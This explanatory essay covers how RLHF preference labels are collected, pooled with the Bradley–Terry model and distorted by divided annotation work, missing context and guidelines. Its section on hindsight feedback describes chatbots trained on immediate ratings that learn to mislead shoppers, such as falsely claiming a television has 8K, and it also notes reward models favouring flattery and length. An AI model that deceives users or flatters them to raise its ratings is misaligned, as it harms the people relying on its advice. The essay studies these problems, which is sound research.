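# How splitting feedback work among annotators distorts the values a model learns

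## How human judgements are collected and turned into a training score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, and nobody has a formula for what makes an answer to an everyday question good. Developers therefore pay people to compare answers, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and train the language model to write answers that score highly. They use comparisons mainly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

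Annotators, also called raters, labelers or reviewers, do the comparing. Few of them see more than a small part of the process. Companies divide the work into microtasks, small pieces that an annotator completes separately from the tasks before and after. They give these to hundreds or thousands of people and merge the answers into one score. Whether this division changes the values a model learns depends on what happens to a judgement at each step.

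### One comparison, from the prompt to the trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My manager keeps booking meetings over my lunch break. What should I say?" The developer's current model writes two responses. Developers like to compare responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies. Response A is a polite two-line message to the manager. Response B is four times as long, expresses sympathy, mentions that the law may guarantee a break, and suggests talking to the personnel department. An annotator reads the question and both responses, consults the guidelines (written instructions on what counts as better), and picks A.

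The record of that pick is a preference label. At its simplest, it contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the annotator thought the response was better than the alternative. Both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label can still be good.

The label then goes into the training data for a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and one response and puts out a single number, r. Nobody ever tells the network what r should be for a given response. Developers get from comparisons to numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

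P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. The score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that a response is good.

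To fit the network, developers pool the labels and look for scores under which the annotators' actual choices were as probable as possible. In practice they minimise this loss over all N labels:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

With the scores above, the annotator's vote for A adds 0.31 to the sum. A vote for B would have added 1.31, because the formula gave it only a 27% chance. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum, so each label for A slightly widens the gap between the two scores and each label for B narrows it. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 70 chose A, the gap would settle at ln(70/30), about 0.85, where the predicted probability of A equals its 70% share of the votes. Real pairs rarely get close to 100 labels. The network makes up for this by generalising, so a label about lunch breaks also shifts the scores of other messages to other managers.

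The loss has no term for which annotator gave a label or why. Adding up the labels this way amounts to a voting rule, though hardly anyone deliberately chooses it as one.

The last component is the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the language model being trained. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, describe a shift towards methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which fits the policy to the labels directly. That method still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula and its assumption. Either way, training pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response, so a response that 70 in 100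 annotators preferred can almost completely replace the other.

### Four ways to split the work

Feedback work is most visibly split among people, and the size of each person's share varies widely across the datasets that developers have documented. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts, four fifths of them from users and the rest from the contractors. About 40 contractors worked on the project, so each would have handled roughly 800 prompts if they shared the ranking evenly. To limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one person. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so the same person could supply 36 labels in one sitting, all in the same mood.

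Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness also keeps one verdict per pair, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has at least three people rate each response. PRISM, an academic dataset, gathered a little feedback from each of many people. It recorded about 8,000 conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, or about five per person. Spreading the work this widely limits the influence of any one person's taste, which can skew the data on a whole topic when there are only 40 heavy contributors, but it also reveals little about each person's taste.

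Companies also split the work across items. An annotator sees the lunch-break question once, between, say, a request for a poem and a question about tax. One worker on the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that most of the work came in 30-minute blocks spent rating responses in real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT. Under this arrangement, workers don't have to check whether their judgements are consistent from one week to the next.

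A less obvious way to split the work is by criterion. The documentation of Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, describes separate ratings of each response for qualities such as instruction following, truthfulness and tone, which the customer can change to suit the project. A first-person account in The Spinoff mentions long documents on how to rate accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, and an assessment to pass before starting work. Separate ratings preserve more information than a bare choice between responses, but the annotator no longer decides how much tone should count against truthfulness. Someone later in the process has to set those weights, or a formula sets them by default.

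Finally, the job of judging replies moves from the person who had the conversation to someone else. In Anthropic's early interface, the annotator talked with the model and then chose between two replies, so the judge knew what the question meant. An annotator who judges a stranger's chat has to guess. However, Lambert reports a question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. A stranger has less reason to favor a reply because it agrees with the prompt's author. But long conversations become impractical to collect if someone else must do the judging, because the prompt's author needs a winning reply before writing the next message.

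### Current practice: Project Lily and the specialists

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes a project with that codename in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations and improve the replies. The investigation draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and real prompts. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's responses. The guides discourage flattery and responses in which the chatbot poses as a person.

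Lily divides feedback work in nearly all the ways described above. Contractors do not see usernames, but some prompts come with a "user memories summary", which outlines the user's past requests and perhaps where in the world they live. Two contractors can therefore judge similar requests with quite different knowledge of the people who made them. OpenAI filters personal details out of the chats, but says the filter can remove too much or too little. Lily also limits what reviewers check for. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which retells the investigation, notes that Lily reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. Its inference that other teams check accuracy is plausible but unconfirmed.

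In the middle stage, the annotator writes a summary of how they read the request, which makes a misreading visible. In an ordinary comparison, the annotator doesn't record this, so a misreading looks exactly like a preference. How much the summary helps depends on whether it goes into training with the rating or only serves to make the annotator think.

Lily is one of several projects. According to an internal document cited in Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

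Lambert's chapter on preference data describes such projects from the buyer's side. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks. Teams use the first weeks to narrow the goals and the method, and they expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. The meaning of "better" can therefore change between week one and week five, and discarding early labels is partly a way to correct for that.

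Annotators often answer on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers then commonly reduce the grade to chosen and rejected before training. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's early work, where annotators used an eight-point scale but the reward model received a binary signal.

Outsiders can verify little of this for the newest models. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest systems is unknown. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The best available evidence comes from older public datasets and leaks, and neither shows how much human labels influence a 2026 model.

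The workforce is also shifting toward specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for the large AI companies. According to a Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. Mercor puts the number of professionals on its platform at about 30,000 a week. In *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了*, 母 (2026) finds the same shift in Chinese data labeling generally, with machines taking over routine jobs such as drawing boxes around cars while firms look for people who know anatomy, surveying or linguistics.

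Hiring specialists does not stop the work from being split up, though. One writer in the Mercor feature, under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for those answers. Each task took hours, but other workers later reviewed the results, and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. Katya's next assignment was to judge chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with Malaysian and Vietnamese users practising English, partly on whether the tone was right. A professional writer can judge English prose, but a learner in Hanoi knows better whether the tone suits them.

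### What "distort" can mean

Labels can go wrong in ways that need different remedies, and treating all these errors as noise confuses the debate over splitting feedback work among annotators.

Random error is the most familiar. An annotator misreads a response, slips, or has no real opinion and picks on a whim. Yeh and colleagues checked part of Anthropic's dataset by hand and found clear examples. In one, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions, and the original annotator preferred a response that went on about board games to one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking together. Slips like this don't favour any particular direction, so combining labels from many annotators mostly cancels them out. In the earlier pair, where 70% of annotators favour A, a single label favours B 30% of the time, a majority of three annotators 22%, and a majority of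 nine only 10%. Splitting the work helps here because one person asked nine times may well repeat a slip that nine people who have never met are unlikely to share.

Annotators who answer in bad faith do limited harm when many others are rating too. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random, or sometimes picking the worst response on purpose, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. The arithmetic mostly supports this. If one label in ten is random, A's share falls from 70% to 68%, and if one in ten is deliberately reversed, it falls to 66%. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.75 or 0.66, so A still scores higher. Bad labels matter more when annotators are nearly evenly split, because a smaller margin takes many more labels to detect.

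Systematic bias is error in the same direction across annotators, so collecting ten thousand more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Lambert lists several known biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and flattery. If tired annotators assume that the longer response B is more thorough, the reward model learns to favour length, and hurry or low pay may strengthen the annotators' habit. Dividing the work among many people dilutes individual quirks, but they all follow the same guidelines, so an ill-judged sentence in those guidelines biases every label.

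Lost information is harder to spot, because every label may be sincere. The record no longer distinguishes situations that call for different behaviour. Suppose again that A gets 70% of the votes. Seven annotators in ten might always choose A and three always choose B, because they disagree about how to talk to a boss, or all ten might be unsure and each choose A seven times out of ten. The training loss gives the same gap of 0.85 in both cases. A sensible assistant might ask what kind of workplace it is in the first case, but in the second it hardly matters which response it gives. More labels of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases, but knowing who gave each label might.

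The format of the question can lose information before anyone pools the judgements. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both responses gave harmful advice, for instance on killing birds or cheating in exams, but annotators had no way to mark both as bad. Their forced choice entered the data as an ordinary preference. Merging judgements loses more information unless someone keeps the originals. For CoVal, a collection of crowd-written criteria for judging responses, OpenAI made both a full version that keeps the wider range of views and a compact one. The compact version has at most four criteria per prompt, all compatible with one another, so training on it leaves out conflicts between criteria.

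Yeh and colleagues studied the items on which their annotators agreed least. They attribute 28% of the disagreement to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, so plain mistakes can explain little of it. The exact percentages are weak evidence because they come from a qualitative reading of part of one early dataset. But if the pattern holds more widely, a developer who treats such disagreement as random error and averages it out is discarding information about what people value.

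All of this presupposes something to measure a label against, and at least three standards are in use, often without anyone naming them.

A reward model is easiest to check against the annotators' average view. Researchers hold back some labels and measure how often the model predicts them, which they call accuracy. A model that gives A a 70% chance in the lunch-break example is flawless by this standard. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the lecture that goes with the textbook, Lambert calls such accuracy a proxy for a proxy, since developers care about how the policy behaves and users care about whether it helps them.

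The affected users may disagree with the annotators even if no annotator makes a mistake. The person with the lunch problem might work somewhere with a strong union and a hostile manager, and prefer B. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels from paid workplaces carry over to end users at all, and whether annotators follow their own values or their instructions. Developers also have a target, the specification they write for the model's behaviour, which may not match what either group wants.

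People's considered judgement is what they would endorse if they had the relevant facts and time to think. It is probably what most people mean by a model's values, but it is the hardest standard to measure because clicks don't record it. Annotators' and users' immediate preferences can't simply replace it, since both groups may enjoy a flattering answer in the moment and later regret relying on it. In its guides, OpenAI tells Lily contractors to mark flattery down, which moves the labels away from what those contractors, and many users, might have picked spontaneously. This is a distortion if the standard is the annotators' unprompted average, but it may well bring the labels closer to considered judgement.

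## What the annotator cannot see

An annotator who compares two responses usually sees only the prompt, the responses and the guidelines. They don't know what the user and the chatbot said earlier, who the user is and why they are asking, or what happens once the user acts on the answer, though any of these could change the verdict. Splitting up the work contributes more to some of these gaps than to others. A developer can show annotators the earlier conversation if it will pay for the reading time. Only the user knows their own circumstances, and they may not want to share them. Nobody knows the consequences when the response appears, and by the time the user finds out, the annotator has moved on to other people's questions.

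### The earlier conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested the effect of hiding a conversation by showing workers different amounts of the same dialogue. The study used 40 written conversations, typically 10 or 11 messages long, in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microtasks, saw selected replies by the recommender with none, some or all of the preceding conversation. Seventy-eight workers in the United States took part in the whole experiment, and three judged each reply under each condition. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they rated the reply on a three-point scale, and for this rating they could also read the user's next message.

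Workers who saw less of the conversation rated replies more generously. For example, a worker who never saw the user ask for something to watch with the children has no reason to object to a reply that recommends a horror film. The researchers call this a positivity bias. In training, it favours replies that look fine on their own but ignore what the user said earlier.

They also measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when workers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They varied the amount of conversation and also tried three short substitutes for it.

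| Context shown to workers | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of what the user wants | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed least about usefulness when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on usefulness to conflicting signals. Sometimes the recommender repeats a film the user has already mentioned, and the user replies that they'll watch it. A worker who has read the whole conversation must decide whether the repetition counts against the recommendation, while a worker who has read only the last exchange sees a happy user. The lower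 agreement may therefore mean that the workers had noticed a real difficulty, not that their labels were worse.

The labels also changed. Workers who saw no earlier messages and workers who saw the full conversation gave the same relevance label 61% of the time, but the same usefulness label only 15% of the time. Random error alone would not make agreement that low. If both groups held the same opinions and expressed them with some error, their labels on a three-point scale should match at least a third of the time on average. The 15% figure is rough because it comes from about 40 replies, but it suggests that seeing the conversation moved the usefulness labels in a consistent direction.

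A simple search for phrases such as "looking for" picked out the user's first request, which did better than the full conversation on both questions and took far less time to read. GPT-4's summaries did worse, and workers complained that they left out the user's emotions. Splitting a conversation into pieces can be harmless if the annotator gets the right piece. But film-seekers in this dataset tend to state a preference early and stick to it, while the user with the lunch-break problem might mention only in the sixth message that the manager has already refused once. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the film-seekers themselves, so they could measure whether workers agreed with one another but not whether they were right.

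### Who is asking, and why

The best answer to many questions depends on who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose response A describes the antioxidants and the benefits for alertness, while response B warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure and suggests cutting down. Suppose also that a healthy student finds A more useful by 2 points on the scale that reward models use, and someone with severe high blood pressure finds B more useful by 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the student would choose A 88% of the time and the patient would choose it only 5% of the time. Neither is mistaken, but an annotator who sees only the question has to imagine one of them, and the label doesn't record which one.

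Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), turn this into a bound on the reward model's error. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two responses and Δ̂ for the model's estimate. Let c be the user's real context and ĉ the context that the model assumes. Then:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the context. The second is the difference caused by assuming the wrong context. Suppose a model has learned the student's and the patient's preferences perfectly, but mistakes the patient for a student. The first term is 0 and the second is 5, the distance from −3 to +2. More labels from healthy coffee drinkers can improve the model's estimate of their preferences, but they don't reduce the second term.

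Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models can use context when they are given it. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A pupil in a nutrition class needs the version with facts about vitamins and history, while a pupil preparing for a business competition needs the one about sales. Without the context, a reward model picked the right response 51% of the time. With a one-sentence criterion, it was right 87% of the time, and 98.5% after training on such examples. When the context was a short story about the user, it was right 75% of the time before training and 96% after.

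The 51% is expected because the researchers built the dataset so that guessing without context would be useless. Ordinary preference data better shows how often context matters. On 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous responses, the specially trained model scored 77.2% without context and 78.1% with a plausible context supplied by GPT-4. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the visitor chose, though such a context can give the answer away. The gain of only about one percentage point from a guessed context means either that the ranking often doesn't depend on the user, in which case an annotator loses little by not knowing them, or that GPT-4 guessed the wrong user.

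Malaviya and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions to vague queries, such as whether the coffee drinker has high blood pressure, along with answers. They showed this context to some human and model raters but not others. The human raters, recruited online, gave 2,700 judgements covering three pairs of chatbots. When raters with and without the context judged the same responses, which the chatbots had written without it, the context raised agreement among people from 71% to 75% for one pair, from 66% to 71% for another and from 71% to 74% for the third. None of these gains was statistically significant. The measure also starts high, because two out of three raters agreeing already counts as 66%. Agreement among the language models acting as raters rose by 8 to 11 points, which was statistically significant.

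Context affected some comparisons between chatbots more than others. With unchanged responses, human raters slightly preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o whether or not they saw the context. They preferred GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when the chatbots had also received the context and could adapt their answers. In another pairing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 shrank from 21 points to 9 when raters saw the context, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. Some of the apparent preference for Claude was evidently based on something other than the user's needs. Surface features may be part of the explanation, since the share of raters' written reasons that cited style, tone, length and the like fell by about 5 to 7 points with context. Raters who don't know what an answer is for still have to choose, so they rely more on features they can see in the answer itself.

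### How well outsiders guess what a user wants

Invented follow-up answers can't show what a real user would have chosen, so some researchers have asked the users. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compares people's own answers with guesses by outsiders who were given a description of each person. The outsiders' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, probably because the descriptions contained too little information.

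*Substance over Style* (2025) makes a similar comparison for coaching chatbots. Users rated their own conversations, 155 in all, on 19 questions, and three experts then rated the same transcripts. The experts' average ratings showed only low to moderate agreement with the users' ratings, though they came closer than language models' ratings did. Coaching experts evidently can't fully judge how the coaching felt to a user by reading the transcript.

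Outsiders do best when the user has stated the relevant fact. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators' labels for social media posts matched the writers' own labels almost perfectly when the writers expressed a feeling explicitly. The annotators did badly on less explicit posts, such as one introducing a new pet dove, which its writer had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Preferences between chatbot responses differ from emotions, but an annotator reading a stranger's flat two-line question faces much the same problem.

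More information about the user helps less than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. A language model that could read the same facts predicted the person's choice 59.6% of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models averaged 58.8%. Some of the misses reflect the users' own inconsistency, since ten participants who repeated the task three days later chose the same side only 68% of the time. But a model trained on users' choices reached 72.8% on people whose choices it had never seen. The model evidently learned something about these people from other users' first-hand judgements that the stored facts alone did not provide. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a comparable failure for personalised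 research reports. Four language models with access to the same material as the users predicted satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

The users in the memory experiment slightly preferred responses that ignored their stored facts, choosing them 41.9% of the time, against 38.7% for responses that used the facts. When the researchers told the chatbot to bring in personal details wherever possible, the gap widened to 49.3% against 34.6%. Automatic judges chose the personalised response far more often than the users did. A human reviewer who has just read a profile could easily do the same and reward a response for mentioning the user's job. This is a reason for caution about giving reviewers a summary of the user's history, as Project Lily sometimes does.

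The profile may also be wrong. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had language models extract lasting facts about users from real conversations and asked annotators to check them. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In a later step, human judges found the personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. Those judges were hired annotators and not the users, so their verdicts are subject to the limitation discussed here, but they are consistent with the first-hand choices.

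The user's circumstances still matter, especially where an answer can do harm. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from three leading chatbots and had a language model score its safety twice, once for a generic user and once with a detailed user profile. The generic score was about 5 out of 7. For users with several serious problems, such as debt, illness and isolation, the same advice scored 3. For users with few problems, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. Adding facts that people say they would mention in a prompt did not close the gap, nor did adding the facts that professionals considered most important. The exact scores depend on a model judge that the researchers did not check against human experts. Still, an annotator who pictures an average user would overlook the danger to the people whom bad advice hurts most.

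### What happens after the answer

Even users can't reliably judge some responses when they first read them. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and can't see the specifications, but the chatbot can. The chatbot falsely claims that one of the sets has 8K, and the pleased shopper gives a high rating and buys it. The shopper learns the truth only at home, so training on the rating rewards the false claim.

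*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by distinguishing foresight from hindsight. An immediate rating reflects the outcome the person expects, and the chatbot's own words shape that expectation. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by helping or by making the person too optimistic. The paper's remedy is to simulate what happens next and show the judge the result before asking for a rating. As long as the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, the chatbot can't raise its rating by making the person too optimistic.

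The researchers tested this on simulated shopping, restaurant and course advice. The training labels came from a large language model, which played both the user and the judge and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers trained one version of a small chatbot on immediate verdicts and another on verdicts given after part of the outcome was known. As training on immediate verdicts went on, satisfaction rose while the actual value to the user fell.

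Then 200 people tried the shopping chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Participants who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The first ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. In the second rating, the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts fell to 2.65, while the other was at 3.71. Their regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

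Liang and colleagues also gave each user a score of 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest available price, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. Users of the hindsight-trained chatbot averaged 0.43. Users of the other chatbot averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. An annotator who compared the two chatbots at the end of the conversation would have had almost no reason to prefer the one that served people better.

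The participants in this experiment were the users, and the first chatbot still misled them, so giving one person the whole job would not be enough to close this gap. But splitting the work removes the chance to correct the rating later, because the person who made the judgement never sees the outcome. It is less clear how far simulating the outcome can replace seeing it. Anyone can check the same day whether a television has 8K resolution, but advice about a difficult manager may take months to play out, and a simulator that is wrong about managers would put its own errors into the labels.

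### Whether more labels would solve the problem

A defender of ordinary annotation could accept all these findings and reply that missing context only adds noise. On this view, one annotator may picture a healthy coffee drinker and another a patient, but the guesses balance out over thousands of labels.

Annotators' guesses about who is asking sometimes average out. Suppose one in five people who ask about coffee has severe high blood pressure, and annotators happen to imagine such a person one time in five. Response A then wins 71% of the votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.92 in the reward model's scores. This is close to the average of the users' true preferences, weighted by their numbers, which is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. More labels would make the pooled score more precise. Averaging works here because the annotators guess independently and their guesses match the real mix of users.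 The developer must also accept giving everyone the same answer, which is still the wrong one for users with severe high blood pressure. Averaging is even safer when the missing fact wouldn't change the ranking, as when someone asks for the capital of France.

But if all the annotators picture a healthy person, A wins 88% of the votes and the gap settles at 2, even with a million labels. Such shared assumptions are likely, because annotators read the same bare prompt and often come from similar places. In the film experiment, for example, workers who didn't see the conversation leaned towards approval.

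In a starker case, Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose which of two responses each user would prefer for every prompt in their test set. Without a profile, their reward model matched one user's preferences 78% of the time but two others' only 31% and 37%. A model that merely lacked information about these two users would have scored near 50%, so the lower scores show that it tended to favor the responses they would reject. Given their profiles, it was right about 80% of the time for both. Because the users are synthetic, the percentages are weak evidence of how common such people are, but they show how a shared default can misrepresent those who differ from it.

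Majority votes make this kind of error worse, through the same arithmetic that makes them so effective against random slips. If each annotator has a 31% chance of choosing what a particular user would want, a majority of three has a 23% chance and a majority of nine an 11% chance.

Agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem either. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online workers to imagine themselves as the film-seekers in 200 conversations and rate 18 qualities. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. For satisfaction, it was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with an average of about five. For how human the recommender seemed, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.41, and by the usual formula, reaching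 0.69 would take about 16 raters.

Averaging clearly helped here, but only in estimating what outsiders think, since the researchers had no ratings from the film-seekers for comparison. They also found that many of the 18 qualities merged into one overall impression. Trust and satisfaction, for instance, hardly varied separately. Annotators asked about something they can't observe seem to answer from their general opinion of the conversation, and five who all do this will look consistent even though none of them could observe what they were rating.

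### The case for situated annotation

If a label omits the circumstances in which it was given, an obvious remedy is to record them. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues call this situated annotation in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024). They draw on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know. They argue that a value such as fairness or kindness only becomes definite in a situation. Two people may both care about fairness and still disagree about what it means, which action would serve it in a given situation, and how much it should count against other values. A click on response A could reflect a judgment about any of these, and the reward model doesn't have the information to distinguish them.

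Their example is a request for advice on stress, where one response offers practical techniques and the other sympathy. A crowdworker under acute stress picks the sympathetic one, and training treats this as evidence that sympathy is better for everybody. Researchers call such unrecorded influences hidden context. Under situated annotation, the worker would also give reasons and describe the relevant circumstances and values. Real users would do the same after the model's release, since developers can't anticipate every situation. For the coffee question, the record might be as short as "A, assuming a healthy adult".

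Even that short note would help separate annotators who disagree about what is good for a patient from those who were picturing different people. Arzberger and colleagues point out, from earlier crowdsourcing research, that giving reasons may also make annotators more careful. Pitis and colleagues suspect that there are fewer relevant contexts than possible responses to a prompt, so money might be better spent on describing contexts than on collecting more rankings. It may also be possible to infer the context from a person's choices. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile from just two of a synthetic user's choices, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 53% to 64%. With 32 choices it reached 76%, compared with 80% with the true profile.

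But the proposal has not been tested as a whole. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in a situation are nearly endless, that people struggle to put their values into words, and that the usual quality checks assume each item has one right answer. In the experiments above, workers also agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full film conversations, and profiles drawn from real chats contained false facts. Reward models may also fail to follow instructions. When Pitis and colleagues instructed one to give poor responses the higher ratings, its ratings still matched the original human preferences on 65% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons.

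Privacy is another obstacle, because the facts that matter most for an answer about health or debt are often the ones people least want a contractor to read. This favours a more modest approach, in which annotators note the assumption behind a choice and, when a wrong assumption could hurt users, developers ask them directly. Someone would still have to decide which assumptions an annotator may make and what to do when the prompt doesn't settle them. Annotators currently rely on their guidelines for this.

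## How instructions and rating criteria decide whose values are recorded

Developers write guidelines partly to make up for missing context, so that a thousand annotators who have never met will resolve the same doubt in the same way. When a guideline settles a doubt, the labels reflect the guideline writer's view rather than the annotators' own. A developer who divides the work among more people needs more guidelines, because more people have to follow the same standard.

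### What one set of guidelines settles

Most developers keep their guidelines private, but NVIDIA published the ones for HelpSteer2, its dataset of about 10,700 prompts with two responses each. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines also include a pass-or-fail safety rating.

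Some of the instructions just fill gaps. If a task needs internet access that the model may not have had, annotators should rate a response that declines above one that makes up facts. They may also assume that the conversation will continue, so a clarifying question can be the best response. Without that instruction, many annotators would probably mark down a reply that asked the user with the lunch-break problem about the workplace, because it doesn't answer the question.

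Other instructions settle questions of value. A response fails on safety if it contains any curse word or hate speech, or if it promotes illegal activity. A screenwriter who wants realistic dialogue for a bar fight might disagree with the rule on cursing, and so might many annotators, but annotators who follow it can't record their disagreement in the safety rating. The worked examples also reflect preferences. In one, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3. Both answers are correct, so the lower score reflects a preference for brevity, which annotators may then apply to other items.

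Clearer instructions seem to have made annotators more consistent. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after NVIDIA and its vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases. They also dropped the most divergent ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, so the clarification accounts for only part of the rise.

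According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators don't normally record which guidelines they relied on for each label. Even careful projects usually lack this record, so if NVIDIA later decided to allow swearing in fiction, it could not simply look up the labels that depended on the old rule. The paper proposes that annotators record the guidelines they used along with each label.

### Personal judgement or a written standard

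Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their personal judgement, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply a written standard. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Most projects have not chosen between the two, and their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

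To illustrate the difference, the researchers split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

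| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

Annotators who used their personal judgement agreed 74% of the time, but their kappa implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because they put most posts in the same category. Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition made none, and the annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion. Apparently, people who are told to apply a standard but don't receive one use their own. This is a concern for developers who ask annotators to choose the more "helpful" or "harmless" response and give them only a sentence or two of explanation.

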